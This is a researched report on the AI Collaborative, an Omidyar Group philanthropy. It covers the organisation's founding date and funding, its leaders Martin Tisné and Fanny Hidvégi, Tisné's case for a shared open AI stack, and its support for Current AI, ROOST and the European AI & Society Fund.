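# The AI Collaborative: its founding, mission and leadership within The Omidyar Group

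## How the AI Collaborative was founded and where it sits in The Omidyar Group

The AI Collaborative is a philanthropic organisation that works with governments, companies, charities and other donors to draw attention and money to public-interest AI, meaning AI built, funded or governed to serve the public. It was founded in 2023 and is part of The Omidyar Group, the collective name for the organisations set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam. Its chief executive, Martin Tisné, came from Luminate, an Omidyar organisation that works on data and digital rights. In February 2025 the AI Collaborative was one of the first funders of Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that launched at a summit in Paris with $400 million in announced backing.

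The AI Collaborative is very probably the same body as the "Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest", though no announcement of a name change has surfaced. The Omidyar Group's current list of its organisations, on *What We Do*, has only the longer name, while an older page, *Initiatives & Grants*, has only the shorter one. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, still uses the shorter name for Tisné's affiliation in the board list on its *Our Team* page.

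### The group and its members

The Omidyar Group's *Guided by Values, Inspired by Possibility* describes the group as a collection of independent organisations. The group says each one runs its own affairs. Its current list has sixteen, including the newsroom Honolulu Civil Beat, the film and television producer Topic Studios, the venture capital firms Flourish and Spero, and the foundations Democracy Fund and Luminate.

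The older page listed the AI Collaborative under "Initiatives & Grants", alongside a $100 million gift to Tufts University and a fellowship at the Santa Fe Institute. This is weak evidence that it began as a project and became an organisation later, since the same page also listed Honolulu Civil Beat, which ran a newsroom.

Omidyar Network is the member most easily mistaken for the whole group, because it carries the founders' name and dates from 2004. According to Omidyar Network's *Who We Are*, the Omidyars finance it, and it consists of a charitable foundation and a limited liability company. The foundation makes grants to non-profits. The company can also buy stakes in start-ups and support "social welfare" organisations, a class of non-profit that US law allows to lobby more freely than charities. Together they have committed more than $1.94 billion since Omidyar Network began. In 2024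 Omidyar Network led a group of philanthropies that invested in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

The AI Collaborative is listed separately from Omidyar Network on the group's list and has its own chief executive, Tisné. Tisné had no part in the handover when Omidyar Network (2026) announced that Michele Jawando would succeed Mike Kubzansky as its chief executive. Tisné is also not among the eight directors and officers named in the 2024 tax return of Omidyar Network's charitable half, Omidyar Network Fund's *Form 990-PF*. Omidyar Network concentrates on the United States and monitors European policy, whereas the AI Collaborative's largest public venture was formed in France with the support of nine governments.

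The Digital Public Goods Alliance's website also suggests that the AI Collaborative is not a department of Omidyar Network. Members of the alliance, a network that promotes open technology for development, post their planned activities there. The alliance's *Omidyar Network* page describes a plan to argue for openness in publicly funded AI through work with "Mozilla, AI Collaborative and OFAI". An organisation would not normally list one of its own departments as a partner between two outside bodies.

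The separation has limits, since the AI Collaborative and the Omidyar Network Fund list the same address. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *AI Collaborative* (2025) gives it as 1991 Broadway Street, Suite 200, Redwood City, California, which matches the Fund's tax return. Independent organisations can share an office and an accounts department, and members of one family's philanthropy have good reason to. But the AI Collaborative may rely on the Fund for more than a mailing address.

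### Omidyar Network's own AI money

Both bodies work on AI, which is where most of the confusion starts. On December 5, 2023, Omidyar Network (2023) announced an "initial $30M investment" in groups working on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The money had three purposes: to widen the range of people who shape the technology, to promote competition and public alternatives to the big companies' products, and to give workers a say in how employers use it. Among the recipients were

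- Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems for flaws and was to expand its auditing work;
- the Collective Intelligence Project, for a series of public assemblies on how AI should behave;
- AI Now, a policy research institute, for work on oversight and concentrated power in the tech industry;
- Economic Security Project Action, for proposals on AI governance, including publicly provided AI;
- the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the technology arm of the main US trade union federation, to bring workers' experiences before legislators.

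Some of the money was also to go to venture capital funds that back companies in fields such as medical diagnosis and chip design. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a news report on the launch, Omidyar Network had commissioned focus groups that autumn to help it choose. Participants wanted immediate harms such as racial bias and deepfakes prioritized over existential risk, the possibility that AI could end or permanently cripple humanity.

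Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation co-chair Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that promised $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network's release *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (October 14, 2025) lists the other founding members as the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Mellon, Mozilla, Lumina and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment; the AI Collaborative is not a founding member.

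Members give out most of the $500 million through their own grants in one or more of five fields (labour and the economy, the humanities, security, democracy and education). Several donors also pay into a pooled fund, from which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors makes the grants. It acts as the fund's "fiscal sponsor", an existing charity that holds and administers money for a project that has no charity of its own. The first pooled grants came in May 2026, when Partnership on AI (2026) announced that it had received $500,000.

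### Before 2023

Omidyar money had funded work on AI governance for six years before the AI Collaborative existed. In January 2017, Omidyar Network, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Knight Foundation set up the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Fortune's *LinkedIn and eBay founders launch $27 million fund to tackle AI ethics* (2017) reported that the founders wanted to bring people such as faith leaders and policymakers into AI research, and that the subjects they had in mind included AI "in the public interest". Martin Tisné was among those who spoke publicly for the fund, and Luminate's website still carries a notice of his television interview about it, *Martin Tisné Discusses Recently Launched Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund*.

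The money supported the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab ran together. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) puts the total at $26 million between 2017 and 2022, slightly less than the $27 million in the launch headline. It lists Luminate as the Omidyar donor, whereas the 2017 report lists Omidyar Network. Luminate began inside Omidyar Network and later became a separate organisation, which helps explain the difference. The 2017 fund and the AI Collaborative are therefore linked by purpose and by people, through Luminate and Tisné, but no document describes the Collaborative as the fund's legal successor.

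### When it began

Searches turn up no launch announcement for the AI Collaborative, so its starting date rests on passing mentions, and these disagree.

The earliest mention is from October 4, 2023, when Partnership on AI (2023) announced Jerremy Holland of Apple as its new board chair. In the same release, it welcomed three new directors, including "Martin Tisne, CEO at the AI Collaborative". This incidental mention is good evidence because the release is dated and Partnership on AI had no stake in when the other organisation began. It shows that the AI Collaborative had a name and a chief executive by early October 2023.

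An author page at a French think tank, Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Martin Tisné*, gives November 2023 as the date Tisné became chief executive. The page also mentions events of 2025, so it was written or updated at least a year later. The one-month gap may only mean that Tisné used the title before formally taking up the post, or that someone misremembered the date. The other mentions don't settle the month. The directory entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide gives only the year, 2023. Paris Peace Forum's *Martin Tisné*, a speaker page for the Forum's 2023 programme, lists Tisné as head of the AI Collaborative but is undated.

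It is harder to tell how much earlier than October the AI Collaborative might have begun. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's survey of AI giving, published on July 24, 2023, quotes a managing director of Omidyar Network at some length and names Luminate, but does not mention the AI Collaborative. A seven-minute article can easily omit a new organisation, though the omission is consistent with a start in the late summer or autumn.

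The third account is wrong. It comes from InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors and classes this one as left-of-center. Its entry, *AI Collaborative*, says the group was formed in December 2023 and that Omidyar Network gave it a $30 million endowment. The date is two months too late to fit the Partnership on AI release, and the endowment claim comes from a misreading.

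### The $30 million that went elsewhere

InfluenceWatch's only cited source for the endowment is an Omidyar Network release of December 5, 2023. The release mentions neither the AI Collaborative nor an endowment. It describes a round of investments by Omidyar Network in other organisations, and Axios also reported it at the time as Omidyar Network funding its partners.

The InfluenceWatch entry confuses Omidyar Network's funding programme with the AI Collaborative, and so credits the AI Collaborative with all the programme's recipients. It lists Humane Intelligence, AI Now, Economic Security Project Action and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute as partners. Some details also differ from the release. InfluenceWatch says the AI Collaborative and Humane Intelligence launched the Collective Intelligence Project together, but in the release Humane Intelligence and the Collective Intelligence Project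 are unrelated groups that each receive money. It also describes the union project as using AI for grassroots lobbying, when the stated plan was for working people to tell their stories to policymakers. The confusion may have come from the release's headline, which says that Omidyar Network "launches a dedicated funding effort" on AI. A reader looking for the origin of an Omidyar AI body in 2023 could take that as the announcement of its founding.

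The Omidyar Network Fund's 2024 tax return lists every grant that the charitable half of Omidyar Network paid that year, $38.06 million in all. The recipients include several groups from the December release: the AFL-CIO Technology Institute ($250,000), the Collective Intelligence Project ($223,000) and AI Now ($150,000). The return lists no grant to an AI Collaborative.

An endowment handed over in December 2023 would of course belong on the previous year's return. But the 2024 return contains enough to estimate what the foundation gave away in 2023. US private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, and they carry forward a record of anything they pay above that minimum. For 2023 the Omidyar Network Fund carried forward an excess of $12.3 million. Its required payout for 2024 was $18.4 million. If the requirement was about the same the year before, then its charitable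 spending in 2023 came to

$12.3 million + $18.4 million ≈ $31 million.

A $30 million endowment would have left almost nothing for the foundation's other grantees that year, which is very hard to believe given that its 2024 list includes well over a hundred organisations. The limited liability company could still have paid, since its spending does not appear on this form, but nothing in the December release suggests that it did.

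InfluenceWatch also says the AI Collaborative began as part of a Biden White House initiative. In that initiative, ten foundations pledged on November 1, 2023 to coordinate their grants around five needs that Vice President Kamala Harris had identified, from protecting democracy to supporting international rules on AI. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) lists two Omidyar organisations as members, Omidyar Network and Democracy Fund. It does not list the AI Collaborative, which had existed for at least four weeks by then. The December release does describe the $30 million as part of this joint effort, so the White House connection is Omidyar Network's, and it entered the AI Collaborative's profile the same way the endowment did.

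Omidyar Network wrote that the ten were "collectively contributing" the initiative's headline figure of more than $200 million, which sounds like new money. But Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported it as the amount they had invested so far, with no figure yet for future funding.

### What is missing from the public record

Tisné's biography at the Paris Peace Forum describes the AI Collaborative as "an initiative of The Omidyar Group", and InfluenceWatch and the group's own lists also place it there. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, a Fortune article on the launch of Current AI, instead makes it part of Omidyar Network, which the article treats as the name for Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy in general. The group's lists are the better authority, as a family can be expected to know which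 organisations it has set up. The distinction matters for tracing Current AI's funding, because Kahn's wording would attribute the contribution to Omidyar Network.

There is no public information on whose accounts include the AI Collaborative. The closest thing to a founding statement is a sentence, nearly identical on the older group page and in the Paris Peace Forum biography, that describes a body "created to help regulate artificial intelligence based on democratic values and principles". The only indication of its legal form is the Civic Tech Field Guide's label, "Non-profit / charity / foundation", a directory category that doesn't establish its legal status. Searches found no budget or tax return in the AI Collaborative's name.

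A separate American charity would normally have to file a public tax return. The lack of one for the AI Collaborative suggests that it is either a company, whose returns would not be public, or a project inside another Omidyar entity, much as Humanity AI's pooled fund sits inside Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. The shared suite in Redwood City is consistent with both explanations. Either way, outsiders could not look up the AI Collaborative's annual spending in a public filing, as they can for the Omidyar Network Fund.

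## Who leads the AI Collaborative and what it wants from AI

The Civic Tech Field Guide describes the AI Collaborative's aim as "Advancing AI in the public interest." According to the Paris Peace Forum's biography of Martin Tisné, the organisation exists to help regulate AI on democratic principles and to "ensure the public has a voice in that regulation".

The biography in the Forum's 2023 programme is entirely about regulation. The directory entry, dated February 20, 2025, nine days after the launch of Current AI, doesn't mention regulation. The omission may only reflect an editor's shorthand, but Tisné's emphasis in 2026 is similar. His main essay of that year is mostly about what governments should build, fund and share, and has little on what they should forbid. He hasn't dropped the subject of regulation, since his Bluesky profile lists "Advancing Global AI Governance" among his purposes.

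### What the leaders mean by "public interest" and "democratic"

Tisné favours medical examples. In the 2026 essay, he argues that a cure for breast cancer will require models that can learn from patients' treatment outcomes and probably their genes. Patients will share this data only if they trust that insurers, mortgage lenders and employers can't use it against them. So "public interest" covers both how useful the product is and the terms on which people supply their data. Tisné also wants ordinary users to have the same control over their data that technology companies already give business customers.

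He told Kahn in 2025 that the main obstacle to AI of this kind is a shortage of data, not of computing power. Governments hold or could create much of the useful data, but the public can't easily access it. He also favoured small models built for one task, which use less energy and are easier for developers to check for bias.

The leaders explain "democratic" less fully. A related source is *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI*, a 2026 essay from Open Government Partnership, which Tisné helped found, though nothing suggests that he wrote the essay. It calls for people affected by AI to take part in decisions about it, and warns that governments that buy systems now without safeguards will find them very hard to replace. Its examples of failures include Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and the algorithm that set British school-leavers' grades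 in 2020.

Governments ran both of those systems, and neither system depended on a powerful model from Silicon Valley. The two cases are good evidence for independent oversight and a right of appeal, but much weaker evidence for the essay's other complaint, that a handful of companies controls AI, because an agency can misuse open software just as badly.

### Martin Tisné

Tisné campaigned for government transparency before he worked on AI. He co-founded Integrity Watch Afghanistan, an anti-corruption group, and Publish What You Fund, which presses donor countries to disclose where their foreign aid goes. He also founded the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, which brought together the largest funders of open-government work.

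From there he helped set up the Open Government Partnership with the Obama White House in 2010 and 2011. More than 70 countries have joined, and their governments agree on reforms with civil society groups. According to the partnership's profile of him, Tisné represented civil society on its steering committee from 2011 to 2016.

He worked at Omidyar Network for much of that time. A 2014 page from OKFestival, a conference on open knowledge, lists him as an investment partner. The Org, a directory of company staff, has him as director of policy from 2012 and investment partner only from 2016, but the OKFestival page is the better guide to his 2014 title because it dates from that year. He led policy and advocacy strategy, and related investments, for a programme on governance and citizen engagement.

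He moved to Luminate in October 2018, according to The Org. He was managing director there and later vice president. He was in charge of data and digital rights, European work and advocacy, according to a speaker page at Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre in Colorado. In May 2019 he also joined the AI Council, a panel that advised the British government.

According to his Paris Peace Forum biography, Tisné helped set up AI Now, which InfluenceWatch names as a partner of the AI Collaborative. The two organizations are therefore connected, but through Tisné's earlier career.

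Tisné has led the AI Collaborative since autumn 2023, and Partnership on AI's board list still gave it as his affiliation in July 2026. His work there resembles what he did fifteen years ago, when a collaborative of donors created the Open Government Partnership, a larger body that governments could join. The AI Collaborative has similarly helped create Current AI.

### Fanny Hidvégi and other staff

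Fanny Hidvégi was the AI Collaborative's policy director by July 2024, according to her speaker page at CPDP, an annual privacy and data protection conference in Brussels. She came from Access Now, a digital rights group. Access Now's *Fanny Hidvegi (Archived Bio)* describes her as its Europe policy and advocacy director, responsible for its European strategy, and she also served as interim policy director of its global team. The CPDP page lists her as Europe director for more than seven years, but that probably includes time in a more junior post, since Privacy Conference 2018's *Fanny Hidvégi* lists her as European policy manager.

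Before that, Hidvégi ran the freedom of information and data protection programme at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union for three years. She then worked on data transfers between Europe and the United States as a fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington. While at Access Now, she gained experience relevant to the AI Collaborative's aim of shaping regulation by sitting on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 ethics guidelines fed into the EU's AI Act.

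Searches found no other named employees. They also found no page from 2025 or 2026 that confirms Hidvégi's post or reports her departure, so she may have left. Both known leaders made their careers in policy and advocacy, and neither biography includes work building AI systems.

### The case for a shared, open stack

In 2025 Tisné told Kahn that the AI market "could go either way", since power could gather in a few firms with proprietary models or spread through open ones. In *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI*, Tisné (2026) developed this idea into a strategy for countries other than the United States and China, in time for an AI summit in Delhi. "Non-aligned" refers to the countries that stayed out of both Cold War blocs, not to "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

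The essay is about the AI "stack", the layers of technology behind a finished product, which Tisné lists as infrastructure (chips and cloud services), models, data and applications.

1. Only the United States and China can hope to control all four layers. For everyone else the cost is too high, and access to expertise and energy is too uneven.
2. Every country still needs AI that suits its own history, culture and public services.
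3. A country is fragile when it depends on the choices of a few suppliers. Open models, which anyone may use, study, modify and share, make it less so, even if it doesn't own them.
4. Models of similar capability are becoming interchangeable. For most public services, the data and the finished product matter more than whose model is underneath.
5. Countries should therefore stop trying to reproduce the whole stack at home. They should share an open one, adapt it to local needs, and invest in data and open-source software.

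Tisné bases sovereignty on resilience, which a country can get by sharing, rather than on ownership. The usual definition requires a country to own its data centres and models, a standard nearly every country fails. Under Tisné's approach, governments would sort the AI stack into parts they must control, parts where they can accept a foreign supplier, and parts that should be open to all. He cites open banking in Britain, where the state opened the market by making banks share customers' account data with rival services when customers asked.

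The spending advice follows from the claim that models are becoming commodities. Tisné points out that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips has doubled roughly every two years for a decade, while ways of sharing personal data safely have barely advanced. Open-source software has a funding gap too. Large companies pay for the projects they use most, but volunteers maintain many of the smaller components those projects depend on.

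Tisné soon had a good example of dependence. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds. Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice, according to the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group. By contrast, no government can switch off a model that a foreign ministry has already downloaded and runs on its own machines.

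### Objections to the open stack

Tisné directly addresses only one objection, that sovereignty hinders innovation. He replies that the real obstacle is long contracts for proprietary products, because they create monopolies. This is a fair point against lock-in, but it doesn't show that a stack backed by several governments would innovate faster than competing companies.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. A lag that short supports Tisné's view that models are becoming interchangeable. But the Centre adds that the leading companies' advantage increasingly lies in what surrounds the model, such as deployment systems, safety tools and help with legal compliance. Open-weight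 models come with none of this, and most European organisations would have to build it themselves or assemble it from several suppliers. The open alternative is least developed in products, where Tisné agrees the value has moved.

Hardware is a harder problem for Tisné. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), which is sympathetic to openness, argues that software can spread almost for free, but an AI model needs computing power, further training and oversight before it is useful, and few organisations can provide them. It proposes public infrastructure to run open models. Tisné accepts that countries need some computing power but considers data scarcer. He may be right about a small diagnostic model for a hospital. For an assistant that millions of citizens use every day, running the model is likely to be the main cost, and a government that rents the machines from an American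 cloud company still depends on others, for hardware rather than for the model.

The strongest open models currently come from China, so a stack built on the best available would depend on one of the two powers from which Tisné wants more independence. This dependence is milder than with a closed service because nobody can withdraw a copy that a country already holds, but future versions could be withheld.

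The essay does not discuss misuse. David Siegel, co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, responded in Fortune (2026) to the objection that a research paper only describes a dangerous capability, whereas a released model has it. Siegel accepts this difference but argues that closed models also leak, that users break their safeguards, and that societies don't classify physics because someone might abuse it. The physics comparison is weaker than it looks, because the United States does classify the design of nuclear weapons. A company can also monitor, repair or withdraw a closed model, but it can't control one it has released.

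Tisné could partly answer this objection by pointing to his preference for small, specialised models, which are less dangerous than the most capable general ones. Most of his argument would still hold under a rule against releasing those general models. But his definition of openness includes no limit on capability, and he doesn't say where he would set one.

Some analysts share Tisné's diagnosis but want something less ambitious. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries map their dependencies layer by layer, spread their purchases among suppliers and insist on technical standards that let them switch. This resembles Tisné's sorting exercise, but without the common stack. An earlier commentary, Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025), does favour a European-led alternative, preferably with American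 participation, but calls it "a formidable undertaking". The choice between managed interdependence and a shared stack depends largely on whether Nigeria, Germany and India would keep paying for something they share. Tisné says they have more in common with each other than with either superpower, but concedes that the forms of cooperation they would need don't exist yet.

### The "left-of-center" label

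InfluenceWatch describes the AI Collaborative very differently, classing it as "political advocacy" and calling it an organisation "dedicated to advancing left-of-center ideology and policy" in AI. The site is a publication of the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank in Washington that investigates foundations, unions and campaign groups.

Most of the entry's factual claims describe Omidyar Network's work. The rest cover little beyond the AI Collaborative's place among the Omidyar organizations, Tisné's job and the partnership with the French government. The entry cites no donation to a candidate, no endorsement and no bill that the AI Collaborative lobbied for or against.

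"Advocacy" is still an accurate description, because the organisation has had a policy director, says it wants to influence regulation, and has a chief executive who publishes advice to governments. It is "political" in the sense that it tries to change public policy, but there is no sign that it works for a party.

The "left-of-center" label is a judgement, but some evidence supports it. An Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *New CEO at Omidyar Network* (2026) called Omidyar Network "left-leaning", so conservative critics aren't the only ones who place the family's philanthropy on the left. Hidvégi spent her career at civil liberties and digital rights groups. Tisné worked closely with the Obama White House. In American politics, support for AI regulation, public investment and limits on corporate power is more common on the left.

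But Tisné's allies have been more varied than the label suggests. He contributed to the open data charter that the G8 countries adopted in 2013, when their host was David Cameron, a Conservative, and he joined Britain's AI Council under another Conservative government. The French government behind Current AI is centrist, and Kahn described its approach as stressing AI's opportunities over its risks. Google and Salesforce also back Current AI. Companies have their own reasons to join such ventures, so their support is weak evidence of ideology, but it fits poorly with the entry's description of a group bent on putting pro-union positions into AI.

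It is therefore defensible to call many of the AI Collaborative's causes and associates "left-of-center" in American politics. InfluenceWatch also makes a claim about the Collaborative's purpose, that it is "dedicated" to advancing an ideology, but the evidence for this comes mostly from another organisation's grants.

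## What the AI Collaborative funds and whom it brings together

The AI Collaborative funds other organisations' projects and persuades governments, companies and other donors to back projects together. Its leaders rarely separate the two roles. Policy director Fanny Hidvégi called one cause it supports a "collective philanthropic effort", and Tisné welcomed another as "exactly the kind of collaborative innovation we need".

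Three projects have public records detailed enough to test this description: Current AI; ROOST, which makes free online safety tools; and the European AI & Society Fund, which supports campaign groups. All three name their backers, but none has published how much the AI Collaborative paid.

### Current AI

Current AI launched on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France hosted in Paris. Its launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), describes a "$400 million investment" and names seven core partners: the AI Collaborative, the French government, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. Nine countries, including France, joined as "country partners". Five more organisations, among them the AI companies Hugging Face and Sakana AI, joined as "supporters", which Kahn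 took to mean they had promised less money.

The other eight countries may have promised no money. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025) describes governments signing a charter that commits them to supporting the partnership. The ministry counts ten signatories, including India, which is not on the launch list.

The new body was to widen access to datasets in fields such as healthcare and education, fund open-source tools, and develop ways to audit AI systems and measure their social and environmental effects.

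Only France's share of the $400 million is public. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts it at €100 million, about $104 million at the February 2025 exchange rate, or roughly a quarter of the total. The other six core partners, and perhaps some supporters and countries, contributed the remaining $296 million or so in unknown proportions. The French ministry gives the total as €400 million, but this is probably a mistake, since the other accounts use dollars and the difference was only about $16 million.

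It is even harder to tell how much of the money the backers have paid. Kahn called the $400 million an "initial endowment", which suggests they had already paid it, but Stanciuc refers to commitments. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*, a page on its grant programme, says that the programme's grantmaking "contributes to" the foundation's commitment to Current AI. This may only mean that the programme pays Current AI from its budget. But if MacArthur also counts grants it makes directly to other groups towards that commitment, as members of Humanity AI do, part of the $400 million will never pass through Current AI's accounts.

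Current AI was slow to start. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and began looking for its first chief executive in July (Current AI, 2025). The job went to Ayah Bdeir, who had led AI strategy at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Bdeir wants a "public option" for AI, free to everyone like the World Wide Web. Stanciuc illustrates the need with a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant and can't get help in her own language.

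In July 2026, seventeen months after the launch, Stanciuc reported that Current AI had only just started spending. That March, *Rapport Sommet de l'IA* (2026), from the French business school École de Guerre Économique, had credited it with financing open-source models for health and agriculture. Given Stanciuc's report, that claim is better read as describing its plans.

The most concrete product so far is an index of existing open-source AI, released around the start of July 2026 and described in *Open Source AI Gap Map* (Willison, 2026). Its first version covers 421 products from 228 organisations in detail, including 266 software tools and libraries, 85 models and 50 datasets. Another 24,400 items have not yet been categorised or scored. Such an index could help a funder avoid paying for something that already exists, but it would use very little of $400 million.

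Current AI also has a much larger target, $2.5 billion over five years. At an even pace it would have needed about $700 million by July 2026, but commitments were still "over $400 million", the level it had advertised a year earlier. This isn't proof of failure, since donors may have been waiting for a chief executive and some results. It is unclear what would count towards the target. Kahn wrote that the foundation hoped to "raise" the money, whereas Stanciuc wrote "mobilise", which could include money that partners spend themselves.

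The AI Collaborative's role in Current AI is clearer as a convener than as a funder. It was a core partner, and its chief executive founded Current AI and chairs its board, according to his biography at the Groupe d'études géopolitiques. The launch brought together a government, two large technology companies and four philanthropies. Whether the venture produces much AI that the public can use will depend on grants that had barely begun in mid-2026.

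### ROOST

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, launched at the same summit with $28 million. It is a non-profit that builds free software for finding and removing harmful material online, such as scams and images of child sexual abuse. Large platforms have their own systems for this, but small ones have to write the software themselves or buy a service that they could later lose. The chat platform Discord backed ROOST partly because it had lost access to Smyte, a safety service it relied on.

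In *Launching ROOST*, a letter thanking ROOST's backers, François names nine founding partners. Four are companies (Discord, Google, OpenAI and the games platform Roblox). The other five are philanthropic: the AI Collaborative, the Knight and McGovern foundations, the Project Liberty Institute and the organisations of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

The AI Collaborative doesn't seem to have been the main convener here. François developed the project at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, and credits Schmidt's staff with helping turn that research into a non-profit within a few months. Mozilla was involved from the start. The AI Collaborative contributed money, and Tisné, as one of the summit's envoys, helped host the launch. François thanks him in both capacities, and President Emmanuel Macron's team for making ROOST "a key outcome" of the summit.

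ROOST has more to show than Current AI. By mid-2026 ROOST had released version 1.0 of two tools that work together:

- Osprey is a rules engine. A platform writes rules that describe suspicious behaviour, and the software checks activity against them as it happens.
- Coop is a review console, where moderators examine doubtful posts and profiles and decide what to do about them.

ROOST also distributes AI abuse-detection models that any organisation can inspect and run. It names Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey. Their use shows that the software works on real services with moderation problems. But all three were ROOST partners at the launch, so their use is weaker evidence that ROOST has reached the small platforms with no connection to the project, which have the most to gain from free tools.

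### The European AI & Society Fund

The European AI & Society Fund is a pooled fund whose grants mostly go to civil society organisations that try to influence how Europe uses and regulates AI. The fund announced in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* that it had brought in €10 million from 18 funders in 18 months.

This fund dates from 2020, and the AI Collaborative, founded in 2023, joined it later. The AI Collaborative's known contributions are an unstated sum and an endorsement from Hidvégi, whom the announcement calls its policy director. The announcement is undated but refers to the fund's 2025 annual report, so she was still in the post in 2025 or later.

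Since 2020 the fund has awarded €13.6 million to groups in 27 countries, or about €2.7 million a year. Its recent fundraising has averaged €6.7 million a year, more than twice the rate at which it used to give money away. Not all of the new money will reach campaign groups, because the donors also pay for fundraising and joint strategy.

The fund credits its own grantees with winning legal protections against social scoring and biometric surveillance, new safety measures for children who use chatbots, and a right to see what is behind the AI systems that run public services. Many people contribute to laws of this kind, so it would be very hard to work out how much of any one victory came from a grant, let alone from one donor's part of it. Still, the fund is the clearest case of the AI Collaborative paying for work towards the aim in its founding statement, to give the public a voice in regulation.

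### Why the totals hide its own giving

It is tempting to estimate the AI Collaborative's contributions by dividing each total by the number of donors.

| Project | Announced total | Main funders named or counted | Average per funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | $400 million | 7 | $57 million |
| ROOST | $28 million | 9 | $3.1 million |
| European AI & Society Fund | €10 million | 18 | €556,000 |

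The averages are correct, but they say nothing about any one donor. If 17 of the European fund's donors gave €100,000 each and the last gave €8.3 million, the average would still be €556,000. The one contribution with a published figure is already far from it, since the Dutch lottery foundation Postcode Loterij gave €1 million. (If that is part of the €10 million, the other 17 donors gave €529,000 each on average.)

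Current AI has the same problem on a larger scale. Without France's €100 million, the average for the other six core partners falls to about $49 million. That is roughly two-thirds of the $75.8 million in grants that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced in all of 2025, and more than the $38 million that the charitable half of Omidyar Network paid to all its grantees in 2024. Equal shares are very unlikely because the partners differ so much in size, though such sums are possible because donors can spread a pledge over several years.

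A list of grants would show what the AI Collaborative funds, and some of its closest peers publish one. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* gives the recipient, purpose, amount and year of each award, for example $400,000 in 2026 to the British fact-checking charity Full Fact to test how accurately language models describe current events. Luminate, Tisné's former employer, publishes similar details for its grants, including a two-year grant of $410,000 to Paradigm Initiative for digital rights work in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa.

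Searches found no such list from the AI Collaborative, and no recipient that has disclosed how much it received. The three projects may therefore be most of its giving or a small part of it. Funders sometimes have good reasons for discretion, as when a grant could expose a campaign group to a hostile government, but that can't explain the missing figures for ROOST and the European fund, which both advertise the AI Collaborative's support.

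Outsiders could still narrow the range, since the tax returns of Ford, MacArthur and McGovern should eventually show what each paid to Current AI. Subtracting those sums and France's from the total would give an upper limit on what the AI Collaborative and the two companies paid together. It would not show how much each of the three paid, and it would not account for any pledge that a foundation meets through grants to other groups.

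### Tisné's overlapping positions

Around the time of the Paris summit, Tisné ran the AI Collaborative, a private funder, while serving as France's special envoy for public-interest AI. The French ministry lists public-interest AI first among the summit's five themes. Current AI came out of that theme with money from both the French state and the AI Collaborative, and Tisné, its founder, became board chair. He also sits on the board of Partnership on AI with people from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Ford Foundation. Google and the Ford Foundation are core partners of Current AI, and Google and OpenAI are founding partners of ROOST. According to the Paris Peace Forum, Tisné has also advised several heads of state on AI policy.

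All of this was public. Kahn gave both of Tisné's main titles in his report on the launch, and Tisné's Bluesky profile still listed both in July 2025, five months after the summit. InfluenceWatch also mentions the envoy role. The official launch release, however, quotes Tisné only as "Founder of Current AI" and does not mention that he led one of the funders or represented the host government.

The main argument for combining the roles is speed. A government may hesitate to fund a new institution until private donors commit, while donors wait for a sign that the government is serious. Someone both sides trust can get them to commit together, and a summit gives everyone a deadline. Tisné had experience of this from the Open Government Partnership. France had its own reasons to take part and provided about a quarter of the money, so it was not simply following a private donor's lead.

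*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, urges donors to go much further and set up an international body for AI themselves. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also praised Current AI, calling its launch "an important contribution" to building AI capacity around the world, according to Computer Weekly. But he was praising the institution, and one can admire Current AI without thinking that its founder should have held all these posts.

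One objection concerns who chooses an envoy's priorities, since voters who can remove a president over AI policy have no such power over a foundation. When the head of a private funder helps run part of a government's summit, and two projects his organisation funds become official results, it is hard to tell whether the government chose them on merit or because they were convenient. They may well have been the best candidates, but other groups with good ideas had no envoy to represent them.

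Current AI's grants could raise a similar conflict of interest. The French ministry lists AI safety tools and the protection of children among the subjects Current AI will fund, and ROOST works on both. If ROOST applied for money, Tisné would chair the body deciding on the application while also heading one of ROOST's founding donors. Nothing suggests that he has misused such a position, and the usual remedy is for the board member concerned to withdraw from the decision.

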